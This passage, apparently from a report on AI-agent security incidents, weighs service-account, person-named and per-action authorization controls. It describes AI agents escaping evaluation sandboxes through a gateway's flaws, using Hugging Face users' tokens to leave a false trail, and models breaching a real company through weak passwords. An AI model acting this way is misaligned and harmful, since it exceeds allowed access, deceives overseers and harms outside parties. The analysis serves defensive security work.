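Investigators should record how they made each link as they work. METR, for example, marked the timestamps it had reconstructed, so readers know not to rely on small differences between them. In its event table, OpenAI gives times to the minute and often states whether an entry is the first confirmed case of its kind, though an earlier unconfirmed case may exist.

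### What the incidents imply for the three views on identity

The Hugging Face attack is the strongest evidence for managing ordinary service accounts carefully. Shared and over-privileged credentials worsened the damage at both companies, and existing methods could have reduced it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that AI does not change the remedy, which is still least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities. This is convincing for the movement between clusters, but less so for agents that can find unknown flaws or steal signing keys, since they may not need the accounts they were given.

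The attack gives little evidence about whether credentials should name a person. Agents used tokens that belonged to Hugging Face's users, and more detail about those users would only have made the false trail more convincing. An agent that signed its requests could have identified itself to Hugging Face, but an agent that has escaped its sandbox can leave out the signature. Inside OpenAI, a named sponsor might have helped on 27 June by having to justify letting the evaluation continue. But a well-kept service account also has a named owner, who might have made the same decision.

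The evidence for per-action authorization is mixed. OpenAI later tested its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky tool calls before they run, on some of the recorded runs. In these preliminary tests, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own products on a known attack, and the results don't show how many harmless actions the tools would also have flagged.

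Artifactory, a gateway meant to serve as a safeguard, was one of the few services that the sandboxed agents could reach. They concentrated on it, found flaws in it, and used it to get to the internet. Because a gateway can be compromised in this way, the services behind it need limits of their own.

Anthropic's cases give little help in choosing between service accounts and credentials that name a person, because the models got in through weak passwords. A gateway could have stopped them by checking the target of each call against a list of systems the test was allowed to attack. That list would have to come from outside the test's configuration, or the mistake that sent a model to a real company's systems could also have caused the gateway to allow the calls.
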